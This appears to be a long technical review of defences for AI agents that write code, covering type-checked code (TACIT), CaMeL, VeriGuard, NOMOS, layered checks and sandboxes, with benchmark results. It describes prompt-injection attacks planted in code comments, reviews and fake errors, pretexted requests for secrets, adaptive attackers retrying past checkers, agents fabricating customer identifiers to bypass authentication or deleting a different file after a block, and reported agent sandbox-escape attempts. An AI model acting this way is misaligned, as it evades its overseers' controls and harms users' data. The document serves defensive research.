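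The simplest remedy is to accept only source text from the agent and refuse macros and build files. TACIT comes close to this because the agent sends snippets and the server compiles them with its own settings. But the six rules of safe mode don't mention macros, so anyone who deploys TACIT should find out how the compiler treats them. If a task requires a full build, the build tool needs a sandbox without stored passwords or network access.

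Compiling a program can also use unlimited resources without running any of it. Amin and Tate note that working out the type arguments in a Java program is undecidable, so a compiler may never finish. A server that compiles untrusted code therefore needs a time limit and should treat a timeout as a rejection. WebAssembly's validator avoids both problems because it only reads the program and takes time roughly proportional to the program's length.

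### Reducing what has to be trusted

One response to these failures is to have a computer check the soundness proof. This removes the risk of a human mistake in a long argument and exposes the argument's assumptions. Amin and Tate found their examples by looking for a step in the proof for a small model of Scala that would fail if the model had null values. *A Path To DOT* (2019) extends that line of work to more of Scala's types, with a proof checked by a program called Coq.

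The model still differs from the language that people use. Amin and Tate suggest that researchers state which features missing from the model are most likely to invalidate a proof, just as experimental papers list threats to validity.

Researchers can also verify the implementation. In 2011, a group at the University of Utah tested C compilers on random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. CompCert, a compiler whose main translation steps have a machine-checked proof, produced wrong code at first, but only because of errors in parts the proof didn't cover. For eBPF, researchers at Rutgers University proved in 2023 that the range analysis in Linux 5.19 was sound, after finding errors in older versions. The proof didn't cover the rest of the verifier, such as path pruning, or the compiler that translates accepted programs into machine code.

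Proof-carrying code doesn't require verifying the compiler, because only the small proof checker and its rules have to be right. A similar approach might work for TACIT. The Scala compiler can save a program with all its types filled in, and an independent tool could check those types without repeating the inference that produced them. The tool would still need correct rules and a correct list of safe library functions.

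Checking compiled code can catch compiler errors like those in Cranelift. After each compilation, a separate program called a validator checks that the machine code has the required property. If a compiler mistake breaks that property, the validator should reject the code. VeriWasm, a 2021 tool, does this for WebAssembly programs by checking that every memory access in the compiled code stays within bounds. Checking the output for one program is easier than proving the compiler correct for all programs.

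| Method | What no longer needs trust | What still does |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof of the type rules | The human argument that the rules are sound | Omitted features, the compiler and the program that checks the proof |
| Verified implementation | The code that the proof covers | Unverified parts and the formal description of the language |
| Small proof checker | The compiler or model that produced the program and its proof | The checker and the rules it applies |
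| Validation of compiled output | The compiler, for the property being checked | The validator and the runtime functions that the program calls |

All four methods still rely on the hardware and on the policy, and a policy can leave out a lot. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 174 controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill and used Z3 to prove key safety properties for every one. The best controller still stalled under some conditions outside the range used during development, because no property required it to make progress. In 81 other test cases, it exceeded force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for a simple handwritten controller. The properties covered the controller's commands but not the resulting forces.

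### Why bug counts don't give a failure rate

It is tempting to conclude from 15 verifier errors in a month that the eBPF verifier is unreliable, or from one hole in twelve years that Java's type system is nearly perfect. Neither conclusion follows. A failure rate for a checker would be:

```
failure rate  =  accepted programs that violate the policy
                 -----------------------------------------
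                          all accepted programs
```

Neither number can be worked out from a bug count, because the count depends heavily on how hard people have looked. A checker that nobody has examined has no known bugs. Sun and Su found their 15 errors that month because they used a new testing method, not because the verifier had become worse. A count also includes errors that developers have since fixed, which no longer affect up-to-date versions.

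One bug in a checker may affect many programs or none. *Wildcards Need Witness Protection* reports that a search for the Java problem in a very large collection of real code found no genuine cases and one false alarm. Programmers apparently don't write such code by accident, so the failure rate from this problem was close to zero for programs not written to exploit it.

An attacker, however, can write a program specifically to exploit the compiler bug. If the compiler has the bug and nothing else prevents the attack, the failure rate for those programs is close to 100 per cent. A language model's training data may include the published examples, and a manipulated model could try many variations. The overall failure rate then depends mostly on what share of the submitted programs are attacks.

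If a checker accepts 1,000 randomly chosen programs and none violates the policy, the failure rate for programs chosen this way is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who knows of an unrepaired bug, because the attacker needs only one program that exploits it and can choose that program deliberately.

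## What agent experiments show about safety and lost usefulness

Several researchers who designed these checks have also tested whole agents, in which a language model writes the programs or chooses the actions. They measured how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Leaks with and without typed secrets

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues built a benchmark around a small software project. One directory held a database, confidential documents and API keys, which work like passwords for programs. An untrusted cloud model ran the agent, and a local model was allowed to read the secrets. The secrets were in TACIT's `Classified` wrapper in one mode and in plain text in the other. A trial counted as secure if no secret content appeared in the agent's output.

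The researchers ran each model through 131 trials in each mode. In 120 of them, they paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted attacks. Some attacks were instructions in code comments. Others imitated system messages, reported fake errors that supposedly required a password to fix, or contained Scala code ready to run. In the other 11 trials, the user's own request was the attack. Five asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency password change.

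| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks from planted attacks, typed secrets | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Leaks from planted attacks, plain secrets | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Leaks from malicious requests, typed secrets | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Leaks from malicious requests, plain secrets | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, typed secrets | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, plain secrets | 83.3% | 88.3% |

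The measured benefit of the types rests on 13 leaks that occurred without them. Sonnet resisted every planted attack on its own, so those 120 trials can't show whether the types helped. The three leaks from planted attacks on MiniMax are also weak evidence. If the types had no effect and the trials were independent, all three would occur in the plain mode about one time in eight. For Sonnet's two leaks, the chance is about one in four. Only the eight leaks from malicious requests to MiniMax are hard to explain by luck, with a chance of about one in 2,000.

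Those requests are unusual attacks because the agent leaked information by doing what its user asked. Odersky and colleagues count this as a failure because the answer passes through a cloud model they don't trust. An organisation that trusts its model provider might not object to a direct request from an authorised employee.

The leak counts also don't separate programs the compiler rejected from attacks the model ignored. The researchers include compiler errors from real runs, so the types did stop some attempts, but in other secure trials the model may never have tried to leak anything.

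The wrapper didn't prevent useful work. Agents summarised confidential incident reports and removed names from employee reviews by passing the text to the local model. Sonnet completed 16 percentage points more tasks with the wrapper than without it, but this is poor evidence that types make agents more useful. Odersky and colleagues suggest the difference may be an artefact of their set-up, because Sonnet often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction.

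### Typed programs instead of tool calls

The same researchers used two public benchmarks to test whether writing typed Scala makes agents worse at ordinary work. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The researchers ran each task ten times to compare standard tool calls with Scala programs that call the same tools. They also counted the programs that failed to compile and needed another attempt.

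| Model | Domain | Solved with tool calls | Solved with typed Scala | Snippets needing a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Airline | 43.8% | 45.2% | 1.58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Retail | 53.3% | 57.0% | 0.32% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Airline | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.43% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Retail | 75.1% | 77.5% | 0.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Airline | 57.8% | 58.6% | 7.93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Retail | 74.6% | 75.5% | 1.57% |

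Scala did slightly better in all six comparisons. Odersky and colleagues credit the typed results and the compiler's error messages, but the agents with tool calls didn't write programs at all. Writing programs often works as well as making single calls, or better, even in languages without these types. A third group of agents writing ordinary Python would have separated the effect of the types and error messages from the effect of writing programs.

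The test also provides little evidence about how well models work with capabilities, because the published signatures of the τ²-bench tools, such as the one for cancelling a reservation, mention neither capabilities nor `Classified` values. It mainly shows that models can write correct Scala for a customer-service task.

SWE-bench Lite is a better test of that, because TACIT's agent had to request access to files and commands through the capability library. MiniMax M2.5 solved 43.3 per cent of the benchmark's 300 real software problems with its usual tools and 41.7 per cent with TACIT, or about 130 problems against 125. Chance could easily produce that difference. But the test covered only one model and one set of problems, and the researchers suspect that TACIT does reduce performance, because coding agents rely on shell commands that are awkward to express through the library.

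A snippet that failed to compile needed only 1.06 to 1.39 further attempts on average, and compiling took less than a second once the system had warmed up. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. In Scala, for example, a dollar sign inside formatted text introduces a variable, so agents got errors when they wrote prices with a dollar sign.

The retry rates are per snippet, so longer tasks are more likely to need a retry. If errors are independent, an agent that writes ten snippets has about a 56 per cent chance of at least one retry at DeepSeek's airline rate of 7.93 per cent, and about a 3 per cent chance at the lowest rate in the table.

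### TACIT and CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public benchmark of simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks with attacks planted in their data. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on it with the two models below but took CaMeL's figures from the CaMeL paper.

| Model | Domain | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, TACIT | Difference (points) | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Successful attacks, TACIT |
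|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | +4.1 | 0 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | −3.3 | 0 of 574 | 0 of 574 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | −8.6 | 0 of 105 | 0 of 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | +62.9 | 0 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| o4-mini-high | Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | −3.5 | 1 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| o4-mini-high | Workspace | 81.4% | 52.9% | −28.5 | 0 of 574 | 0 of 574 |
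| o4-mini-high | Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | −21.0 | 0 of 105 | 0 of 105 |
| o4-mini-high | Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | −5.7 | 0 of 140 | 1 of 140 |

The TACIT paper describes TACIT's task success as in a range "comparable" to CaMeL's. That is fair for banking and for Gemini on workspace tasks, but not for o4-mini-high on workspace and Slack, where TACIT completed roughly a third fewer tasks than CaMeL. CaMeL did better in six of the eight combinations of model and domain. Averaging Gemini's results over the four domains would hide CaMeL's advantage, because CaMeL failed almost all travel tasks with that model.

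With both models, TACIT completed the most tasks on travel and the fewest on Slack. One possible reason is how the researchers adapted the benchmark. In the Slack tasks, every tool that reads data returns a wrapped result, even the tool that lists channels, so the agent has to write programs for data it can't see. In the travel tasks, only reviews and calendar entries are wrapped, and the agent can read prices, addresses and opening hours.

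CaMeL also keeps tool results from its planner and still reached 81.4 per cent on workspace, so hidden data can't be the whole explanation. Hidden errors may contribute. When a function fails inside the wrapper, TACIT conceals the error so that it can't reveal a secret. The program then appears to have worked, but the user sees nothing. The agent's instructions include a long warning about this.

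The low attack counts probably came mostly from keeping untrusted text out of the agent's conversation, which is also how CaMeL protects its planner. The adapted tools for sending money and email require no capability in their published signatures, and the instructions tell the agent that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. This suggests that the compiler didn't stop the agent from sending something while it processed wrapped data. The results are therefore probably better evidence for keeping untrusted text out of the conversation than for capability types.

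The comparison also has no undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have failed anyway. Peters-Gill and colleagues did test agents without CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, and 87 per cent of attacks on them failed.

AgentDojo recorded one successful attack against TACIT. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, and the attack counted as successful because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. Odersky and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of the scoring, since the policy lets public reviews reach the user. No program exceeded its permissions, but the attacker's advertisement did reach the user, who could have acted on it.

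### VeriGuard against a simple judge

VeriGuard's main test used Agent Security Bench, which includes attacks that use planted instructions, false entries in an agent's memory and hidden triggers in its planning. Without a defence, about half or more of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Miculicich and colleagues report that none succeeded with VeriGuard.

They also tested a much simpler defence, which asks a language model whether each action complies with the policy. It stopped every attack too. The difference was in how much work the agents completed:

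| Model | No attack, no defence | Attacked, simple judge | Attacked, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, the simple judge's published averages are 4 to 6 points lower than the averages of its four separate results, so VeriGuard's advantage with these models may be smaller than it looks. VeriGuard still does better, which Miculicich and colleagues attribute to its stopping only the harmful part of an action. On tasks with instructions planted in tool results, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 91.5 per cent with VeriGuard and 46.0 per cent with the simple judge.

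VeriGuard still reduced usefulness in some cases. GPT-4.1 completed 28.0 per cent of tasks when the attack was in the user's message, compared with 64.5 per cent without an attack. In a separate test of web agents that had to obey rules about who may do what, about 9 per cent of VeriGuard's refusals with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 blocked legitimate requests.

A benchmark on which an unproved judge stops every attack can't reveal the benefit of a proof, which might appear only against harder attacks.

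### LACUNA and ETAS measure other things

LACUNA comes from the same research group as TACIT. Its published results measure task success and retries, not resistance to attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that require searching many documents. The agent answered 27.1 per cent of the questions correctly and needed 0.7 retries per question. The compiler rejected 8.6 per cent of the generated snippets. If each rejection led to one retry, the agent wrote about eight snippets per question.

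On τ²-bench, LACUNA solved 76.0 per cent of 392 tasks, which Zhao and colleagues describe as on par with the baseline agent. This result can't be compared directly with TACIT's on the same benchmark, because the tests used different models and LACUNA's covered four domains while TACIT's covered two. The model also has more to do in LACUNA, where it has to divide a task into nested calls and write the code that connects them.

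Tan and colleagues report that ETAS's compiler and monitors enforced exactly what they should have in every test. The researchers wrote the test programs and coding-agent scenarios themselves, so the result shows that the software follows its design on those cases, but it doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed.

Their other figures concern efficiency and repeated improvement. Compiler optimisations reduced execution time by 23.2 per cent across 26 workflows. Shortening the text sent to the model reduced input by 67.8 per cent across 12 workflows, counting only runs that gave the right answer both before and after shortening. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 69.9 to 78.9 per cent over five rounds in which the system revised its own agent programs. The compiler checked each revision, but the experiment doesn't show that these checks caused the improvement.

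### What happens after a blocked action

A defence can stop almost every forbidden action and still leave the agent unable to do most of its work. *The Verifier Tax* (Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents with software that intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication check, and when the software blocked those, they made up more.

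The study used two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which might have completed few tasks safely under any rules. Dantas and colleagues found no replication of the study's figures and give those figures their lowest certainty rating. They mention another benchmark with a similar pattern, in which the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while obeying every safety constraint.

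An agent can still complete its task when a check blocks one of its actions. Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers the model towards a permitted tool call while the model is still writing its output. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. A compiler error in TACIT may work similarly, since the model gets an explanation and another attempt before the program has changed anything. But better feedback won't help if no permitted program can do the task.

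Few published figures show how much time these defences take. Dantas and colleagues compiled figures for six systems that enforce rules on running agents, but only AgentSpec had a measured time, which was milliseconds per rule. Their table has no number for LlamaFirewall, a set of filters that Meta uses in production. None of the 38 studies in their survey reports how much longer a complete task takes with a defence in place.

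These numbers also can't be compared directly with TACIT's, because rules are evaluated at each action, while code is compiled once per snippet, which may contain many actions. VeriGuard calls a language model to prepare the inputs for each decision, so it probably takes far longer than AgentSpec. In most cases, the extra model calls likely take longer than the checks themselves.

### Attackers who know the defence

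Most benchmark attacks are fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker sees what the defence blocks and changes the attack until something works. Odersky and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks unchanged, so those attacks were not adaptive. Their own benchmark went a little further by planting Scala code that reads secret files. But the attacks they describe rely on persuading the model, and none targets known gaps such as permitted outside commands or leaks through timing.

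The agent's instructions may even have helped the defence. In one example from the version for travel tasks, a second model is told to summarise hotel reviews while "removing misleading or low-quality details", and at least one of the benchmark's attacks was in hotel reviews.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted an attack to CaMeL's weak point, the boundary between separately protected agents. The attack succeeded, although the same kind of protection stopped almost all the standard attacks in their benchmark.

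They also repeated an existing attack that uses public data to trick a database agent into reading private records. With CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials, and the agents answered harmless questions as accurately as before. Five trials are very few, since an attack that works 45 per cent of the time would still fail all five about one time in twenty. The study also isn't fully independent of CaMeL, because Ilia Shumailov worked on both.

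In its tests of five models, separating instructions from data between agents reduced the number of tasks they completed. The loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. If this trend continues, results from 2025 models such as o4-mini-high may overstate the loss for newer ones.

Independent confirmation is also scarce in the wider field. Dantas and colleagues found that no claim in their survey rested on a study that several independent groups had replicated. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems whose coverage they compared, only LlamaFirewall had been explicitly evaluated against adversaries. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, and a single reviewer did most of the selection, so they may have missed relevant work.

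A more informative test of a compiler-based defence would give attackers the compiler, the library and the policy, and let them submit programs directly instead of through a model. TACIT's threat model assumes that the agent cooperates fully with the attacker, but Sonnet resisted all 120 planted attacks, so the type checker had no malicious code to reject. With direct submission, every trial would test the check itself. A separate set of ordinary tasks could measure how much useful work the check prevents.

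## When a second layer adds protection

The compiler and a sandbox can both stop the contracts program from sending a contract to a stranger, so a leak seems to require both to fail. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Even Meijer, who wants proof before execution, describes real security as "a series of hoops". The second layer adds less protection if both layers fail on the same programs.

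### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one layer misses 1 per cent of unsafe programs and another misses 2 per cent. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the rates multiply:

```
both miss  =  0.01 × 0.02  =  0.0002  =  0.02 per cent
```

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for any number of independent layers.

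Now suppose that 0.5 per cent of unsafe programs exploit a weakness that the two layers share. Each layer's own miss rate is still 1 or 2 per cent, but the joint rate changes:

```
both miss, shared weakness      0.5    per cent
both miss, by coincidence       0.0075 per cent
total                           about 0.51 per cent
```

The two layers are now about 25 times as likely to fail together. The second layer is still worth having, because it halves the share of unsafe programs that get through, from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But nobody could have predicted this from testing the layers separately, since those tests give failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent in both cases.

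*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10 per cent of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. The paper is about training safe AI systems, but its conclusion also applies to untrusted code: a less reliable layer that fails in different conditions is often worth more than a more reliable one that fails where the existing layers do.

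The failure rates multiply only if each layer could stop the violation on its own. TACIT's limit on file paths, for example, needs both the compiler and the library, so if either fails, the program can read the wrong file. With the same illustrative rates, this protection would fail in almost 3 per cent of cases. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends layers that cover different failures. That is a good reason to have several layers, but when one of them fails, the others don't reduce the harm.

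### How often layers fail together

Testing layers on the same cases shows how often they miss the same ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this with 1,119 proposed agent actions, including 560 that a system should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for patterns. The others were four language models that judged each action.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
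|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

```
n = ln(P) / ln(g)
```

`P` is the share of unsafe actions that every layer missed, and `g` is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two language models in the table are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, while the patterns and the model are equivalent to about 2.1.

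Improving one layer may not improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the pattern layer's own miss rate fell from 13.4 to 10 per cent. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed.

Neither these results nor Yang's statistical tests establish that patterns and language models fail independently. Both layers judged single actions, so the study doesn't show how a compiler and a sandbox would perform together. More importantly, the actions were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who knows both layers would look for an action that neither catches. Actions that both miss could then matter far more than their share of ordinary cases suggests.

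Two layers built separately can still fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which people independently wrote programs from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training made similar mistakes on the hard parts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the same pattern in programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Using different models helped, but their programs still failed together too often to count as independent. If a second model writes another checker from the same policy, it will probably repeat some of the first model's mistakes.

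### Causes that layers share

The simplest reason for both layers to fail together is a wrong policy. If an administrator forgets to mark a directory of draft contracts as confidential, TACIT's compiler treats the drafts as ordinary text, and a taint-tracking monitor gives them a public label. The drafts can then leak even though both layers work correctly. Likewise, a monitor that used Meijer's requirement without its frame condition would let the agent delete every text file, just as the verifier did.

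Layers can also share code. In TACIT, by Odersky and colleagues, the compiler relies on a library's declarations, and the runtime executes functions from the same library. Suppose a programmer adds a translation function to the library and wrongly declares it pure, although it contacts an online service. The compiler would allow the function inside `map`, and the library would send the contract to the service.

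A sandbox with the network turned off would block that connection because the sandbox doesn't rely on the library's declarations. VirtusLab, a software company that published a guide to Scala's safe mode, recommends combining compile-time restrictions with a sandbox. The runtime checks it describes inside the trusted library are a weaker backup against mistakes in that library.

A team will find it harder to keep its layers from sharing the same assumptions. If everyone believes that the model behind `summarise` keeps no text, they will write types that allow contract text to reach it, labels that mark it as an authorised reader, and network rules that permit the connection. All three layers fail if the model's operator stores the text the model receives.

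### Errors in rules compiled from a written policy

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured what can go wrong when a language model turns a written policy into rules. The NOMOS system has a model read the policy five times and propose rules. Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work with the available tools and keeps the rules that most of the five readings support. While an agent works, a gate checks its tool calls against those rules.

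When a model proposed rules from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, 29 of 79 airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules had structural defects. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. In a separate test without any checks on the rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't function.

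A rule that never blocks anything can be harder to notice than one that blocks everything. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a rule against unknown recipients checked for an argument named `recipient`. Several tools it was supposed to guard had no such argument, so the rule never applied to them. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials, all through these tools. After an automatic check found the mismatch and replaced the rule with a broader one, no attacks succeeded.

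Structural checks can't determine whether a rule means the same as the policy. These examples passed them:

| The policy | The rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | Block payment requests while a bill is overdue | The gate would have refused 47 of 49 requests in successful runs |
| Passengers may change cabin but not flights on a basic economy booking | Block every change to the flight booking | The gate refused permitted cabin upgrades |
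| Create only calendar events that the user requested | Allow an event if the user requested any change | An attacker's event got through after the user asked for an email |

Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations and caught the payment error before using the rule. This method reveals rules that block too much, but it can miss rules that are too permissive.

NOMOS also shows that separate sets of rules can share assumptions. To count violations, the researchers wrote a second set of rules by hand. Both the handwritten and the compiled rules left out two retail clauses, one about where refunds may go and another about exchanging an item for itself, and both blocked the permitted cabin upgrades. Comparing them couldn't reveal the upgrade mistake, because the handwritten rules agreed with all 228 airline refusals that the compiled rules would have made in recorded conversations.

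A language model that reviewed a sample of the calls helped expose the two missing clauses. It was less accurate than the handwritten rules, but it was useful because it made different mistakes. Of its 77 disagreements with the rules, 30 were clear mistakes by the model, but three revealed real violations that the rules had missed. After the researchers added the two clauses to the rules, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent.

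The gate still reduced violations among calls that change data from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop. These rates cover only the clauses in the handwritten rules. The researchers work for the company that developed NOMOS and haven't released its implementation, but have published the rules it enforced.

### When the agent can try again

An agent that writes code can revise a rejected program and submit it again. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting unsafe code accepted, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of `k` attempts succeeds is:

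```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^k
```

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

In practice, repeated attempts to get unsafe code past a checker aren't independent. A deterministic checker gives the same answer whenever it receives the same program under the same conditions, and small variations of a program often fail for the same reason. If a checker is sound and its assumptions hold, the chance that it accepts a program violating the property it checks stays at zero, however many attempts are made.

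An average rate can also hide large differences between systems. Suppose one checker in a thousand has a flaw that the agent's first program exploits, while the others have none. The agent's average chance of having succeeded is 0.1 per cent after one attempt and still 0.1 per cent after 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a less extreme version of this effect in language models that attempt problems repeatedly. The chance that all attempts fail drops exponentially for a single problem, but the average across problems can drop much more slowly because some are far harder than others.

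Learning has the opposite effect. A compiler's error message may help the model write a better attack, and a trick that defeats a layer once may keep working. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who learn to defeat defences one at a time. With the illustrative miss rates of 1 and 2 per cent, an attacker who can't learn needs about 5,000 attempts on average to get past both layers at once:

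```
no learning:       1 / (0.01 × 0.02)       =  5,000 attempts
with learning:     1 / 0.01  +  1 / 0.02   =  about 150 attempts
```

The attacker who learns needs about 100 attempts to defeat the first layer, then another 50 to defeat the second while reusing the trick that defeated the first.

A limit on attempts makes both strategies harder. Since TACIT snippets that fail to compile usually need only one or two more attempts, a limit of five or ten rejections in a row would probably interrupt little honest work. A second, higher limit should cover the whole task and carry over between sessions. Otherwise, the agent could reset its count by submitting a harmless program or starting a new session.

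Logging matters because each attempt could reveal the attack. If each of 150 attempts has an independent 2 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that nobody notices is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. The log should separate ordinary errors, such as a misplaced dollar sign, from attempts to use a capability inside a pure function. It should also record which layer stopped each program. Programs that the compiler accepted but the sandbox blocked deserve particular attention, because they may have exploited a flaw in the compiler.

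Blocking an action can also lead the agent to do something worse. In one NOMOS test, the user asked an agent to delete file 11, but the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the number 1 appeared in the user's request as a list number. NOMOS does limit retries after a failed action, because each attempt to change data uses up the user's confirmation. If a booking fails, for example, the agent has to ask the user again before retrying.

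### How sandboxes fail

Sandboxes have failed because of kernel flaws, excessive privileges, misconfiguration and bugs in the software that manages containers. A container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat every restriction the kernel enforces. A virtual machine adds another barrier by running its own kernel, but the software that separates virtual machines can also have flaws.

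*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that deliberately adds known types of weakness to containers, which capable models could find and exploit. As *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points out, the benchmark doesn't show how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses. That study instead compares sandboxes by how much of the host they expose, their past vulnerabilities and how quickly their developers fix them, but a list of known flaws doesn't give a failure rate for either sandboxes or checkers.

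*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both documented coding agents trying to escape their sandboxes during internal tests in mid-2026, and that none of the attempts succeeded against properly hardened environments.

Checking code with a compiler before it runs in the sandbox can help because many attacks on a kernel need operations that safe mode forbids, such as starting an arbitrary process. An attacker would need a flaw in the compiler or library as well as one in the sandbox. The check doesn't protect against outside commands that the agent has permission to run.

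### The contracts program with two layers

The contracts program could combine TACIT with a sandbox around the whole process, including the library. The sandbox would block all network access except the connection to the local model that `summarise` uses, and the program would have no permission to run outside commands.

| Clause | Main layer | Backup | What both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only the contracts directory | The compiler forces file access through the library, which checks each opened file's location | The sandbox hides all other user files | A file that somebody put in the directory by mistake |
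| 2. Write only the summary file | The program holds a write capability for that file alone | The sandbox makes all other files read-only | The loss of an earlier summary under the same name |
| 3. Send contract text nowhere else | The `Classified` type and redacted output | The sandbox blocks other connections, and the agent software discards the program's output | Text that the local model keeps, and leaks through timing |
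| 4. Stay within time and memory limits | The runtime stops the program at its limits | The operating system stops the whole process at slightly higher limits | Waste within the limits |
| 5. Cover the right contracts | The library compares the files it opened with a list that the user approved | The user checks the names in the summary | A contract that the user forgot, or an important change that the summary omits |

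The sandbox's network rule isn't enough for clause 3, because if a compiler bug let the program print a contract, the agent software would send the text to the cloud model over its own connection. The contracts program doesn't need to print anything, so the agent software can discard its output and error messages and report only whether it finished. That report reveals at most one bit per run, much less than a contract. However, the agent then can't diagnose a program that fails while it runs. The compiler's error messages can still go to the model safely, because they appear before the program has read any contracts.

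The first two clauses have a strong backup as long as the layers don't share a configuration. If the library and the sandbox both read the permitted directory from one settings file, a typo would affect both. An administrator could set the sandbox's limits separately and prevent the software from starting if they don't match the library's. This would catch a mistake in only one of the settings, but not a mistake in both because the administrator and the user misunderstood which directory to permit.

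For clause 4, the backup must run outside the program's process, because a fault that stops the runtime from counting could also disable a second counter in the same process. Calls to `summarise` need their own time limit.

Clause 5 has the weakest protection. Software can check part of it against the approved list, but the list and the final review both depend on the same user. A colleague who knows the contracts would provide a more independent check. For routine comparisons, preventing an occasional omission may not be worth the colleague's time.

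### What layering costs

An unsafe program gets through only if every layer misses it, but any single layer can block a safe one. Two layers that wrongly block 5 and 10 per cent of legitimate tasks will together block 14.5 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but only 10 per cent if the mistakes overlap completely. Layers with different weaknesses therefore tend to protect better but also block more legitimate work.

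Even one strict layer can keep agents from completing ordinary tasks. With the NOMOS gate, agents in AgentDojo completed 76 percentage points fewer ordinary Slack tasks and 5 points fewer travel tasks, though chance could explain the travel difference. The gate usually let agents act only on names and addresses that the user had mentioned, but many ordinary Slack tasks require the agent to follow a link or use a name that it finds in a message. The attacks work the same way, so a second layer with the same rule wouldn't help tell them apart from ordinary tasks.

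Each layer also has to be configured and updated, and some add privileged code. VirtusLab mentions attaching a custom eBPF program to a container to filter its access to files and the network. The program could restrict the agent well, but it would also add code to the kernel.

A second layer can also create false confidence. One of Yang's language models referred 47 of the 560 unsafe actions to a person instead of allowing or blocking them. Five of the study's conclusions depend on whether these referrals count as successes. Referrals protect a system only if someone is available to review them and doesn't approve everything out of fatigue.

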